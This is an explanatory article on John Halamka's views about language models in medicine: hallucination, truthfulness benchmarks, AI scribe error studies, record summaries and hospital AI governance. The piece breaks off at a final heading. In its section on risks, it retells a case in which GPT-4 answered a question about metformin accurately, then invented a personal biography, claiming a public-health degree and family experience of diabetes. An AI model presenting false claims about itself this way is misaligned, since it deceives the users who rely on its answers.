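# John Halamka on generative AI and large language models in medicine

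## Who is John Halamka, and what does he think can go wrong with language models in medicine?

John Halamka is an American emergency physician and the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the unit of the Mayo Clinic that supplies data and AI tools to hospitals and developers. He is also a prominent commentator on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. He has set out much of his thinking in columns with Paul Cerrato, a research analyst at the Platform, and the views in those columns belong to both men. Generative AI came to most doctors' attention on November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. About a million people signed up within five days, according to Cerrato and Halamka's *The Evolution of Generative AI for Healthcare*. Halamka wants hospitals to use the technology, but to start where a mistake does little harm and to keep a person in charge of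 clinical decisions.

Halamka studied at Stanford and at the University of California's San Francisco and Berkeley campuses, according to Packt's *John D. Halamka, M.D., M.S*, a publisher's biography. He spent most of his career running hospital computing. CXOTalk's *Dr. John Halamka, Mayo Clinic* reports that he was chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for more than 20 years. He also held a Harvard professorship in healthcare innovation. The New York Academy of Sciences' *John Halamka, MD, MS* reports that he has worked on health information strategy for over 40 years. In February 2025 he chaired the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that writes guidance on testing and using health AI, according to Southwick (2025), *Mayo Clinic’s John Halamka*.

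### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative model that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On July 13, 2023, Halamka and Cerrato, in *Generative AI*, explained this with an example from Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine and biomedical data science. A model gives the sentence "Where are we going" a probability by multiplying a chain of smaller ones, where the upright bar means "given":

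P(where are we going) = P(where) × P(are | where) × P(we | where are) × P(going | where are we)

If a model's training text held only two sentences, "Where are we going" and "Where are we at", the model would give "going" and "at" a probability of 0.5 each after "Where are we". A real model learns such probabilities from billions of examples. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process, without checking whether the sentence is true.

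Speaking to the American Medical Association (AMA) in March 2023, Halamka concluded from this that the sentences have "no thought behind them" (*ChatGPT and AI integration in health care with John D. Halamka*). An expert quoted in Health Data Management's *ChatGPT* called this description technically correct but misleading, because predicting the next word well may take a great deal of understanding. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, made a related point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

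Halamka's practical worry is that the accuracy of generative AI is hard to check. Predictive AI outputs a risk or a classification, which can be compared with what is actually there. For example, he said in March 2023 that human readers miss about 20% of lesions in colonoscopies and that Mayo's software cuts that to 3%. With predictive tools "you can measure truth", he told Siwicki in *Generative AI 'not reliable yet,' says Mayo Clinic's John Halamka*. A generative model gives a slightly different answer to every prompt, and he asked how anyone could assess the accuracy of that. He said generative AI is "not transparent, it's not consistent, and it's not reliable yet". The interview dates from the second half of 2023, because Siwicki refers to a showcase by Mayo and Google that June, and Russell, in the podcast episode *Generative AI 'not reliable yet', John Halamka*, quotes the interview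 at length and treats 2023 as the current year.

The contrast holds up, though inconsistency is probably the less important part of it. Answers vary largely because the software picks at random among the likely next words, and an engineer can switch that off. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) did this in *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by always taking the most likely word. The answers were still often false, and rewording the instructions still changed how often. A free-text answer has no recorded outcome to check it against, so somebody has to read it and judge each statement.

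### The risks he lists

The first risk is hallucination, a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources. In *Is It Time to Incorporate Large Language Models into EHRs?*, published on August 22, 2023, Halamka and Cerrato retold a case that Peter Lee of Microsoft Research and colleagues had published that March in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Lee's group asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, about the diabetes drug metformin and got an accurate answer. When they asked how it knew so much, it replied that it had a master's degree in public health, had volunteered with diabetes charities and had "some personal experience with type 2 diabetes in my family". Halamka had his own example from March 2023, a press release about a Mayo partnership that ChatGPT wrote for him. It was eloquent and, in his words, "totally wrong". He corrected the facts and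 still finished in five minutes instead of an hour, which is part of why he recommends starting with paperwork.

Halamka also worries about what goes into the models. In *Preparing for the World of Generative AI*, published on February 1, 2023, he and Cerrato objected that chatbots often rely on unfiltered internet and social media content. They also pointed out that a model is only as current as its training data, which they dated to before 2021 for ChatGPT, a serious flaw in a field where knowledge changes so fast. By August they had also objected that no commercial vendor would disclose who had done the fine-tuning, the later round of training that shapes a model's behaviour. They thought it unlikely that medically trained staff had taken part. They added that a doctor could not click on a sentence to see which training material lay behind it.

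Halamka's last concern is bias. At the HLTH conference in Las Vegas in October 2023, he warned that every stereotype in the literature would end up in generative AI. As an example, he told a reporter to type "women cannot" into ChatGPT and predicted completions such as "women cannot drive", which he had seen a couple of weeks earlier. When the reporter tried it, ChatGPT instead produced a paragraph on why blanket statements about women are inappropriate. MedCity News' *How Mayo Clinic Is Approaching Generative AI Risk Mitigation* describes the exchange and attributes the change to OpenAI's refinement of the model.

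An example of a model's failings can become outdated within weeks, so anyone who quotes Halamka on what ChatGPT does needs to give the date. The bias may remain even after the example stops working. A polite answer to a crude prompt reveals little about whether a model would interpret the same chest pain differently in a man and a woman. Ngo and Sakhaee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, similarly cautioned that a good score on a standard test of gender bias means only that the test detected none.

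### Where the 25% figure comes from

Halamka and Cerrato supported their February 2023 warning by citing a 2022 Stanford report, which they said found that most generative models were truthful only 25% of the time. When the AMA's interviewer repeated the figure to Halamka a month later, he didn't dispute it.

The column's wording matches Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index* (2022), an article that accompanied the report, but the article's claim is narrower. It concerns how models trained on internet text performed on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, as of September 2021. The article adds that a model had reached 43% by December 2021, more than a year before Halamka and Cerrato cited the lower number.

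TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Lin and colleagues did not design it to estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. They tried their first batch of questions on the largest version of GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, threw out those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions. A few of the 817 are medical. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help. But the questions cover 38 categories, including law and conspiracy theories, and none involve summarising patient records or diagnosing cases.

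The score also depends on what counts as truthful. Lin and colleagues counted "I don't know" as truthful, and the best model they tested scored 58%, against 94% for a human. When answers also had to be informative, the model scored 21% and the human 87%. In a multiple-choice version, no model did significantly better than random guessing. The 25% looks like one of the stricter scores, since the charts in Ngo and Sakhaee plot answers that are both truthful and informative. The original test was done before ChatGPT existed, on GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J and a version of Google's T5. Evans, Lin and Hilton later reported that OpenAI had achieved large improvements on the benchmark by fine-tuning GPT-3 to be more truthful.

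The figure was a fair reason to distrust the raw models of 2021 on questions that tend to draw out common myths. It was out of date as a description of "most generative models" in 2023, and it never measured the error rate in medicine.

### Does bad training data explain hallucination?

In March 2023 Halamka told the AMA that models hallucinate because they learn from Reddit, the discussion site, and not from a medical journal such as *JAMA*, so they are only as good as that material. Taken literally, this is too strong. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, lists the usual sources as Wikipedia, Reddit, news articles, books, blogs and scientific papers. But the broader idea that models copy human mistakes has some support. TruthfulQA tests for this, and in 2021 the largest models generally did worst on it, as one would expect if they had learned the myths more thoroughly.

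Kalai and colleagues accept copied errors as one factor among several. Their main result is that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. The argument compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model that can't tell the two apart can't reliably write only valid ones. For a base model, meaning one that has been through only the first stage of training on a mass of text, they prove that

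error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The middle term is small when there are many possible wrong answers, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. That leaves the sorting error, which is large for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Medicine has many such facts. For the model, a side effect described in a single case report is much like an obscure birthday.

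Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally able one that abstains. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 90%.

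The metformin case fits this account better than it fits the Reddit one. The model's information about the drug was accurate, but it invented a biography. Each part of that biography is presumably true of somebody who has written about diabetes online, so removing misinformation from the training data would not have removed what those people wrote.

Halamka's later position is also hard to reconcile with his first explanation. In March 2023 he expected healthcare-specific models from credible sources within "the next couple of quarters". Southwick reported that in February 2025 Halamka told an audience at the ViVE conference that "there is no such thing as hallucination-free generative AI", whatever vendors might claim. He made no exception for models with better sources. He was right to add "at the moment". Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.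 A system that answered from a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of little clinical use.

### What better sources can and cannot fix

His first remedy was to change the training data. In October 2023 he said Mayo would train models from scratch using only curated, de-identified clinical information from its own patients, hoping to lose some of the "stereotypes and mythology and memes" that come with Reddit. This would help with copied myths, and Mayo would know what its model had learned from, but facts that appear only once would still be a problem, and a narrower body of text may well contain more of them. The model would also still go out of date. Halamka conceded in the same interview that bias would remain, because some patients, such as those who live in rural areas or are afraid of clinicians, never get into the records.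 He and Cerrato had noted two months earlier that training from scratch is generally very expensive, and that nobody knew whether the cheaper option of further training an existing commercial model would make it better for healthcare. By June 2026 Mayo was working with Microsoft on a large medical model that the companies said should support earlier and more accurate diagnoses, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Mayo's latest AI bet*.

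The second remedy is to control the text a model is given when it answers, without changing the model itself. In 2023 Halamka asked for "more controls on sources of information" and for answers that a doctor could trace. The standard technique for this is retrieval, in which software searches a set of trusted documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The chatbot that Mayo Clinic Platform launched in November 2026 draws on Mayo's own medical knowledge base, according to *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026). Retrieval directly addresses outdated knowledge, since a hospital can replace a document without retraining the model, and it gives the reader source passages to check.

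It also makes answers more accurate. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores for three leading models, all of which now have successors. The benchmark's questions are general, so the scores don't measure error rates in medicine.

| Model | From memory | With web search | Keeping to a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
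| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Search helped all three, Claude the most. The last column is more worrying for a hospital because it suggests that a model can be given the right document and still stray from it. Adding citations doesn't solve this problem. In an early study of four AI search engines, described by Stanford HAI, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that about half the statements had no supporting citation and about a quarter of the citations did not support the statement they were attached to. Ngo and Sakhaee had warned in 2022 that false answers with sources may do more harm than those without, because they look authoritative and readers may not follow the links.

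Ashwin Nayak of Stanford and colleagues found the same weakness in clinical text, in a 2023 study that Halamka and Cerrato summarised that August. They had ChatGPT write the history of present illness, the part of a medical note that describes how the patient's complaint developed. Without careful prompting, the drafts contained many details that were not in the source text, most often the patient's age and gender. The researchers then had the chatbot check and correct its own draft twice. Senior physicians who did not know who or what had written each note graded the final versions within one point, on a 15-point scale, of notes by medical residents.

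## Why does he start with paperwork, and is paperwork low-risk?

Halamka starts with paperwork because he thinks errors there are less likely to cause harm. In his March 2023 interview with the AMA, he pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medical software by risk, and he applied the same test to ChatGPT. He thought that if a doctor used it to appeal an insurer's refusal to pay a claim and it got some facts wrong, the errors would be unlikely to hurt anybody. If a doctor used it to diagnose a complex condition, the potential for harm would be high. He therefore expected hospitals to begin with administrative uses, not diagnosis or treatment, and to have a person correct the facts in each draft.

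In return, hospitals get relief for overworked staff. Clinicians were resigning and retiring, and Halamka called reducing their burden "a huge win". He had helped to create some of that burden. In KFF's podcast interview *What AI Can Do — And What It Can’t* (May 2026), he recalled chairing a national panel on health computing standards in 2009 and asking federal agencies what they wanted doctors to record. One wanted every implanted device, another wanted 40 quality measures, and a third wanted signs of infectious disease. Each request was sensible, but together they came to 140 items that a doctor had to enter during an 11-minute visit.

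Halamka is surely right to rank drafting an appeal as less risky than making a diagnosis, but a bad appeal can still do harm. If it gets the facts wrong, it may fail, and the patient may have to pay for the treatment or go without it. That harm is slower than the harm from a wrong diagnosis, though, and the insurer has good reason to look for mistakes in the letter.

Correcting a draft can take very little time, as it did with the press release that ChatGPT wrote for Halamka. The draft had the right form, with an announcement, quotes from two chief executives and a conclusion, so he only had to replace the facts, and he saved about 92% of the usual hour. He already knew the facts, so he could spot each error without looking anything up. Somebody who knew nothing about the partnership would have had to check every line with the people involved, and would have saved much less time.

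### From letters to clinical notes

Halamka was interested in automated notes well before ChatGPT. In 2018 he and three colleagues published "The digital scribe". According to Leung's summary in *AI Scribes in Health Care* (2025), "The digital scribe" predicted three stages. Doctors would first write notes with the help of dictation and templates. Software would then help turn conversations into summaries, and eventually it would handle the documentation itself, with human help only for exceptions. Leung thought health organisations were now moving firmly into the second stage.

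In August 2023 Halamka and Cerrato wrote that "a case can be made" for using language models for medical notes. Their main evidence was a study by Nayak and colleagues in which ChatGPT's histories of present illness earned nearly the same grades as residents'. According to Advisory Board's *How is ChatGPT at taking clinical notes?* (2023), the 30 graders read four histories by residents and one by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The graders scored the residents' histories higher for detail, but correctly identified who had written what only 61% of the time.

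That result is less impressive than it sounds. The histories came from three scripted interviews about chest pain, not from real patients. HealthDay's *AI produces history of present illness summaries comparable with residents* (2023) reports that the acceptance rate for the chatbot's histories rose from 10.0% to only 43.3% by the final round. Halamka and Cerrato described the chatbot as finding its own errors between rounds. According to Advisory Board, the researchers used the errors in each draft to rewrite the prompt. A busy clinic would need somebody else to do that work in advance.

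Halamka and Cerrato also cited Preiksaitis and colleagues, who wanted ChatGPT kept out of medical documentation because it might corrupt the record and spread bias. They replied that most clinicians don't write carefully reasoned notes to begin with, and that the model would supply only a "skeleton note" for a human to edit.

Hospitals went on to adopt AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. Halamka usually calls this ambient listening. Southwick quotes him defending it in February 2025: "it's not perfect, but what's the risk if it goes bad? Pretty small."

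On the same occasion he said that a Mayo system in Arizona and Florida did "100% of the nursing charting without the nurse having to touch a keyboard", and that a human looked at everything before signing off. In May 2026 he told KFF that Mayo's chief nursing officer was aiming for a shift without a keyboard. He said nurses spent about half the working day at a keyboard and spoke of reducing that to 5%. The later statement is more modest, but the two may be compatible, since a nurse whose charting is automatic might still type other things, and the first may have described only some wards. Halamka gave no error rate for the nursing notes in either account. Leung had found few studies of scribes used by clinicians other than doctors.

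### How much time do scribes save?

The best evidence on time comes from randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla or no scribe for two months from November 2024. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the group without a scribe. DAX users spent 1.7% less, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may well be larger. Survey scores for burnout and workload also tended to improve with both products, but the doctors knew whether they had a scribe. The researchers want larger trials to confirm those findings.

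A second trial followed 66 practitioners for 24 weeks and staggered when they started using a scribe. Consultant360 reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day and that work exhaustion also fell.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who had received a scribe with 6,772 who had not, at five US academic health systems. Relative to the change among clinicians without a scribe, those who received one spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, reductions of about 10% and 3%. They also saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe,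 so the groups may have differed in other ways.

These savings are real but far smaller than 92%, partly because only about a third of adopters used their scribe in at least half of their visits. Even those frequent users saved 27.3 minutes, about 16% of their previous documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the time saved on writing goes into other work, including checking notes for accuracy. A doctor can't correct a note as quickly as Halamka corrected his press release, because the note contains more and some of it matters a great deal.

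### What scribes get wrong

For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who had volunteered to try an AI scribe rated 356 of its draft notes from their own visits in July and August 2024. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The last column shows the number of errors scored 4 or 5.

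| Type of error | Notes with the error | Notes where it was potentially serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something from the visit that the scribe misattributed or included by accident | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the notes raised no concern, and 5.3% contained at least one potentially serious error. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. A third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

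Halamka's defence depends on doctors catching such errors. In the vendor's editing data for 960 notes, doctors left 14.9% unedited. Many of those drafts presumably needed no changes. If doctors had skipped editing regardless of whether a draft was sound, about 8 notes in 1,000 (0.149 × 0.053) would have entered the record with a potentially serious error. The true figure could be lower, because an obvious mistake prompts an edit, or higher, because a doctor can edit the wording and still miss the mistake.

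Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because the doctor can't see them in the draft and has to remember what is missing. The doctors at Davis typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit. Their position was something like Halamka's with the press release, except that their memory was fading and they had perhaps seen several other patients since.

AI scribes have done worse in other tests. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Raters who did not know the source of each note preferred the human ones in all five cases. The widest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the humans scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.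 Some recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise or masks, as NEJM Clinician points out, but clinics have those too. A fairer objection is that the humans were writing from a recording with no patient in front of them, so their notes may have been better than the hurried ones Halamka and Cerrato had in mind in 2023.

Government staff in Ontario tested scribes from 20 approved vendors and found at least one problem with each, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports. Nine of the 20 (45%) produced hallucinations, and more than half recorded incorrect medical information. These are shares of vendors, so they don't show how many notes contain errors. Still, most of the products noted a different drug from the one prescribed in the test conversation, according to CP24 (2026). That is hard to reconcile with "pretty small", though the results apply only to products in use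 through summer 2025.

Halamka's own account had become more guarded by 2026, when he and Cerrato warned in their column *Is There an AI Scribe in Your Future?* that AI scribes may bring more errors into the patient's record and weaken doctors' judgement. They cited a British evaluation in which scribes eased doctors' mental load and sped up documentation, but the notes were too long and the record contained more errors. They also quoted a physician who feared that fluent drafts make it easier "to offload some of the reasoning medicine requires". They suggested that a lighter mental load may offset any such loss, but Leung had listed the effect of AI-written notes on clinical reasoning among the unknowns.

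The same column reports that in six quarters, AI scribes went from expensive products to a free feature of electronic record systems. A hospital that no longer has to buy a scribe may also find it easier to switch one on without testing it.

### Summaries of records that the reader hasn't read

ChatEHR, a tool built at Stanford, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's entire electronic record. In another 2026 column, *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, Halamka and Cerrato praised Stanford's precautions and wrote that the team "only discovered" 0.73 hallucinations and 1.6 inaccuracies per summary. At that rate, 100 summaries would contain about 73 hallucinations and 160 inaccuracies.

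The figures come from Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. They broke each summary into single claims and compared these with the patient's record. They counted claims with no support in the record as hallucinations, and claims that contradicted it, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5, as inaccuracies. They measured the rates on 719 summaries, from a 10% sample of conversations between September and December 2025, not on the 23,000 sessions to which Halamka and Cerrato linked them. Half of those summaries had no more than one unsupported claim, but the average was 2.33, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. If the sample is typical, clinicians received roughly 5,000 hallucinations and 11,500 inaccuracies in twelve weeks.

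"Only" might be fair if most of these errors were trivial, or if doctors make as many when they skim a long record. The averages can't show whether either is true, because they count harmless and dangerous errors equally. But when Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from an earlier pilot, they mostly found events in the wrong order, confused lab values and vital signs, actions attributed to the wrong person, and mistaken care plans, such as a lung investigation confused with a heart one. Several of these could affect treatment decisions.

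A summary of a patient's record is also much harder to check than the press release was, since doctors often ask for one because they haven't read the record. In its training video, Stanford stresses that users must verify the output before they base a decision on it. Shah and colleagues, however, estimate the tool's value by assuming that each query saves ten minutes of searching, and a doctor who verifies every claim will spend a good part of those ten minutes doing so.

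In a 2024 pilot at Stanford, a language model drafted shift summaries from data that nurses had charted, and only one in eight summaries was usable. The result doesn't apply directly to Mayo's plans, because its system works from conversation and models have improved since then, but it does suggest that nursing documentation needs its own tests.

### When paperwork guides treatment

An appeal letter goes to an insurer, but a clinical note stays in the patient's record and other clinicians act on it. The doctor who saw the Davis patient knows the patient doesn't have diabetes, but an emergency physician who reads the record a year later may order tests or choose drugs as if the patient did. Software can also repeat the error. Shah and colleagues checked each claim in a summary against the record, so a summary that repeated a scribe's mistake would have passed.

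A scribe might also affect care during the visit. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compares 20,302 notes from two Massachusetts hospital systems. Notes by AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than the others. Yet the odds that the doctor made a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient were 17% lower at visits with an AI scribe than at visits without a scribe in the same period. Visits with a human scribe showed no significant difference. The study used existing records, so it can't establish that the scribes caused the gap, and nobody yet knows whether the patients did worse. The AI scribes may have recorded mild complaints that needed no treatment, or doctors may be less likely to act on a symptom when they don't have to write it down.

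Halamka's rule can still work if hospitals apply it according to how a document will be used. A wrong drug dose in a clinical note could do harm much closer to that of a wrong diagnosis than to that of an error in an insurance appeal. Writing the note feels like paperwork to the doctor, but the next doctor may rely on it to treat the patient.

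## What does he want a hospital to check before and after it deploys a model?

Before a hospital deploys a model, Halamka wants it to find out whose data the model was trained on, how well the model works for different groups of patients and how much harm a wrong output would do. He wants the hospital to keep checking the model for as long as it is in use. When he described Mayo's procedure to KFF in May 2026, he started with predictive AI because predictive, generative and agentic AI (software that takes actions itself) have "slightly different characters". He returned to testing generative AI only near the end of the interview, when he suggested a check that he said nobody had built yet.

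### Data cards, model cards and six ranks of risk

Every algorithm at Mayo has a data card that summarizes whose data it was trained on. Halamka explains why with a hypothetical example in which Mayo builds an algorithm from the data of its 10 million patients in Minnesota, with "lots of Scandinavian Lutherans", and somebody runs it in rural Georgia. The algorithm might or might not work there, but the hospital can at least tell from the data card that it needs to check.

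A model card summarises a model's performance, with separate results by race, ethnicity, age, gender and zip code. Halamka described a real case from about 20 years ago, in which MedStar, a health system in Washington, DC, had developed algorithms on patients who mostly had private insurance. Microsoft then moved them to a clinic six blocks away, where most patients were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. "It didn't work at all," he said, perhaps because the patients ate differently or took their medicines less regularly. He told the story from memory and gave no figures. If it is right, it makes a stronger case for local testing than the Georgia example does, because a hospital might not think to run a new test for a clinic down the street, while the difference between Georgia and Minnesota is obvious.

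Halamka calls the last step before approval "qualification". Mayo asks what would happen if the algorithm were wrong, then assigns it one of six risk levels. His low-risk example is an algorithm that wrongly tells a man to eat more vegetables and walk 10,000 steps a day, where the likelihood of harm is "probably zero". His high-risk example is an algorithm that injects insulin automatically, because a wrong dose could put the patient in a coma from low blood sugar.

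Besides the size of the harm, the two cases differ in whether anyone can reject the algorithm's output. The man can ignore the advice about vegetables, while nobody gets a chance to refuse the insulin. If the same insulin algorithm only suggested a dose to a nurse, a wrong dose would be just as dangerous, but the nurse might stop it. The risk also depends on the patient, because some people with kidney disease have to limit the potassium in their diet, and a sudden increase in leafy greens can weaken the blood thinner warfarin. So a hospital should rank the risk of each use of an algorithm for the patients who will get it, rather than rank the algorithm by itself.

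Halamka did not describe the four ranks in between or say which tests each requires. The hard cases, such as AI scribes, probably fall in those ranks.

### Who approves a tool at Mayo

Halamka said approval takes a week or two once the cards and the rank are ready. In their 2026 column on oversight, Halamka and Cerrato wrote that an executive-led process had reviewed over 100 clinical AI applications that year. Staff can't use a clinical application until it has been through this review, which also covers user training, privacy, security and how the tool fits into the clinic's work. For complex tools that could affect urgent or critical decisions, Mayo also requires a qualified clinician to review the output and make the decision every time the tool is used. How well this rule works depends on how well clinicians catch the tool's mistakes.

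Much of the testing happens before that week or two. Richard Gray, who runs Mayo's Arizona operations, explained the process in Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic’s more than 500 AI models*. Many models first go through a research protocol and Mayo's institutional review board, the committee that also reviews the safety of clinical trials. A team under Micky Tripathi, a former federal health technology official, then helps decide whether the evidence is strong enough, who will own the tool and how Mayo will monitor it.

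Mayo has used this process mostly on predictive AI. In 2025, Tripathi said on the Nemours Children's Health podcast *Well Beyond Medicine* that Mayo had 97 AI tools in daily use and that only "a few of them" were generative.

Gray also described a generative project that failed. Patients who come to Mayo for a second or third opinion bring long records from elsewhere, and two teams tried to make these easier to review. One organised the records and made them searchable. The other used a generative model to summarise them and answer questions, and Gray, a surgeon, found this approach more attractive. But the model did not perform as expected and the technology partner stopped investing in it, so Mayo now uses the searchable version. Gray concluded that a hospital should never depend on a single vendor's model. Mayo could not have learned from a data card or a model card that its partner would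 stop investing, so a hospital needs to ask about that separately.

### Why checking continues after launch

A model that passes every test can still stop working when its patients change, which Halamka calls data drift. His example was an algorithm to predict who would benefit from remote care, built on data from people who sought it in January 2020, when about 3% of patients saw their doctors remotely. When Mayo deployed the algorithm in March, the pandemic had begun and the share rose to 93%, which he said made the algorithm "completely useless".

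The arithmetic supports him: even if everybody in the original 3% carried on with remote visits, they would have made up only about 3% of remote patients afterwards (3 ÷ 93). The algorithm had been trained on people who chose remote care when most patients didn't, and it was now being applied to nearly everybody else. No test in January could have revealed this. The pandemic was an obvious change, but a hospital could easily overlook a slower one, such as a new housing development that brings in younger patients, unless somebody is measuring the results.

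Halamka wants hospitals to monitor a model much as drugs are monitored after approval, by continually checking whether each use brought benefit or harm, followed by "constant fine tuning". The comparison is useful, but monitoring a model is harder because a vendor can update it at any time, while a drug's formula stays the same. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the old model card no longer describes it and the hospital has to test it again.

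These checks cost money. On August 31, Diaz (2026) reported in *Mayo AI chief* that Mayo's chief AI officer had found maintenance costs for clinical AI "far higher" than expected. After paying once for a tool's approval, a hospital keeps paying to monitor it for as long as it is in use, and every new tool adds to the cost.

### What the Coalition for Health AI adds

Halamka told KFF that he and others set up CHAI because hospitals had no shared idea of what was good enough. He took the argument from malpractice law, where a doctor whose patient does badly has committed malpractice only if the doctor departed from the community standard of care. Health AI had no such standard, he said, so each hospital had to invent its own data card and risk ranking. If thousands of organisations agreed on one version, a hospital could adopt that instead. CHAI announced Halamka as chair of its board in March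 2024, and KFF's host still called him "a chair" of the coalition in May 2026.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, is guidance for hospitals that CHAI wrote with the Joint Commission, which accredits them. It says that before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool, how it checked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients, which was the question that mattered at MedStar. The guidance recommends using CHAI's Applied Model Card to collect information on risks, biases and limitations. It also advises hospitals to agree with vendors on how the hospital will learn of updates, and to report safety problems confidentially to an independent body so that others can learn from them.

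The guidance includes generative tools in its definition of health AI and has no separate requirements for them, so the same advice applies to a chatbot as to a risk score. Some of that advice, such as "comparing AI outputs to a set of known parameters", is much easier to follow for a risk score. CHAI has a working group on generative AI, and in July 2026 it started an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and expand their use of the technology, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026).

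Like Halamka's view of paperwork, the guidance has the weakness of grouping documentation with administrative work. The Joint Commission and CHAI want frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions, but only periodic ones on tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks". A hospital that followed this literally would check its AI scribe no more often than its software for appeal letters.

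In 2026 CHAI followed up with detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. The certification covers how a hospital manages AI, not the AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so a certified hospital could still be using a bad tool.

CHAI originally meant to have the products tested too. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs", and its chief executive, Brian Anderson, later promoted a plan for roughly 30 of them. He told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed in early 2025 and had been a misstep, because clinicians were more interested in monitoring after deployment (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*). CHAI now works with companies that sell software for managing AI. But monitoring can't fully replace a test before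 launch, because some patients may already have been harmed by the time it detects a problem. Hughes (2026) reported on December 2 that Anderson now sees proving that the tools work as the industry's biggest obstacle (*CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). The labs might have supplied some of that proof. States are now setting up their own testing schemes.

### Can a small hospital do this?

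Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. A rural hospital can't afford that. Halamka didn't expect much help from the Food and Drug Administration either, and said in May 2026 that it would regulate with "a bit of a light touch". He thinks Mayo should do the work for other hospitals. Mayo qualifies tools itself, then recommends them to its affiliates, of which there are about 50, mostly community hospitals. He called this a "societal responsibility" of institutions that have the expertise.

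This would help a great deal, because Mayo can examine a vendor's evidence and security once for all 50 affiliates and reject the worst products. But Mayo can't tell an affiliate how a tool will perform on that affiliate's patients, as Halamka's own stories about Georgia and the clinic six blocks away show. The affiliate still has to try the tool on its own cases. The guidance lets hospitals get monitoring from their vendors, which is cheaper but leaves vendors evaluating their own products.

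Gray says hospitals with fewer resources don't need to copy Mayo and can start with commercial AI scribes. They would avoid the cost of building anything, but the errors in Ontario's approved products suggest that somebody would still have to check the notes.

### Who should write the rules?

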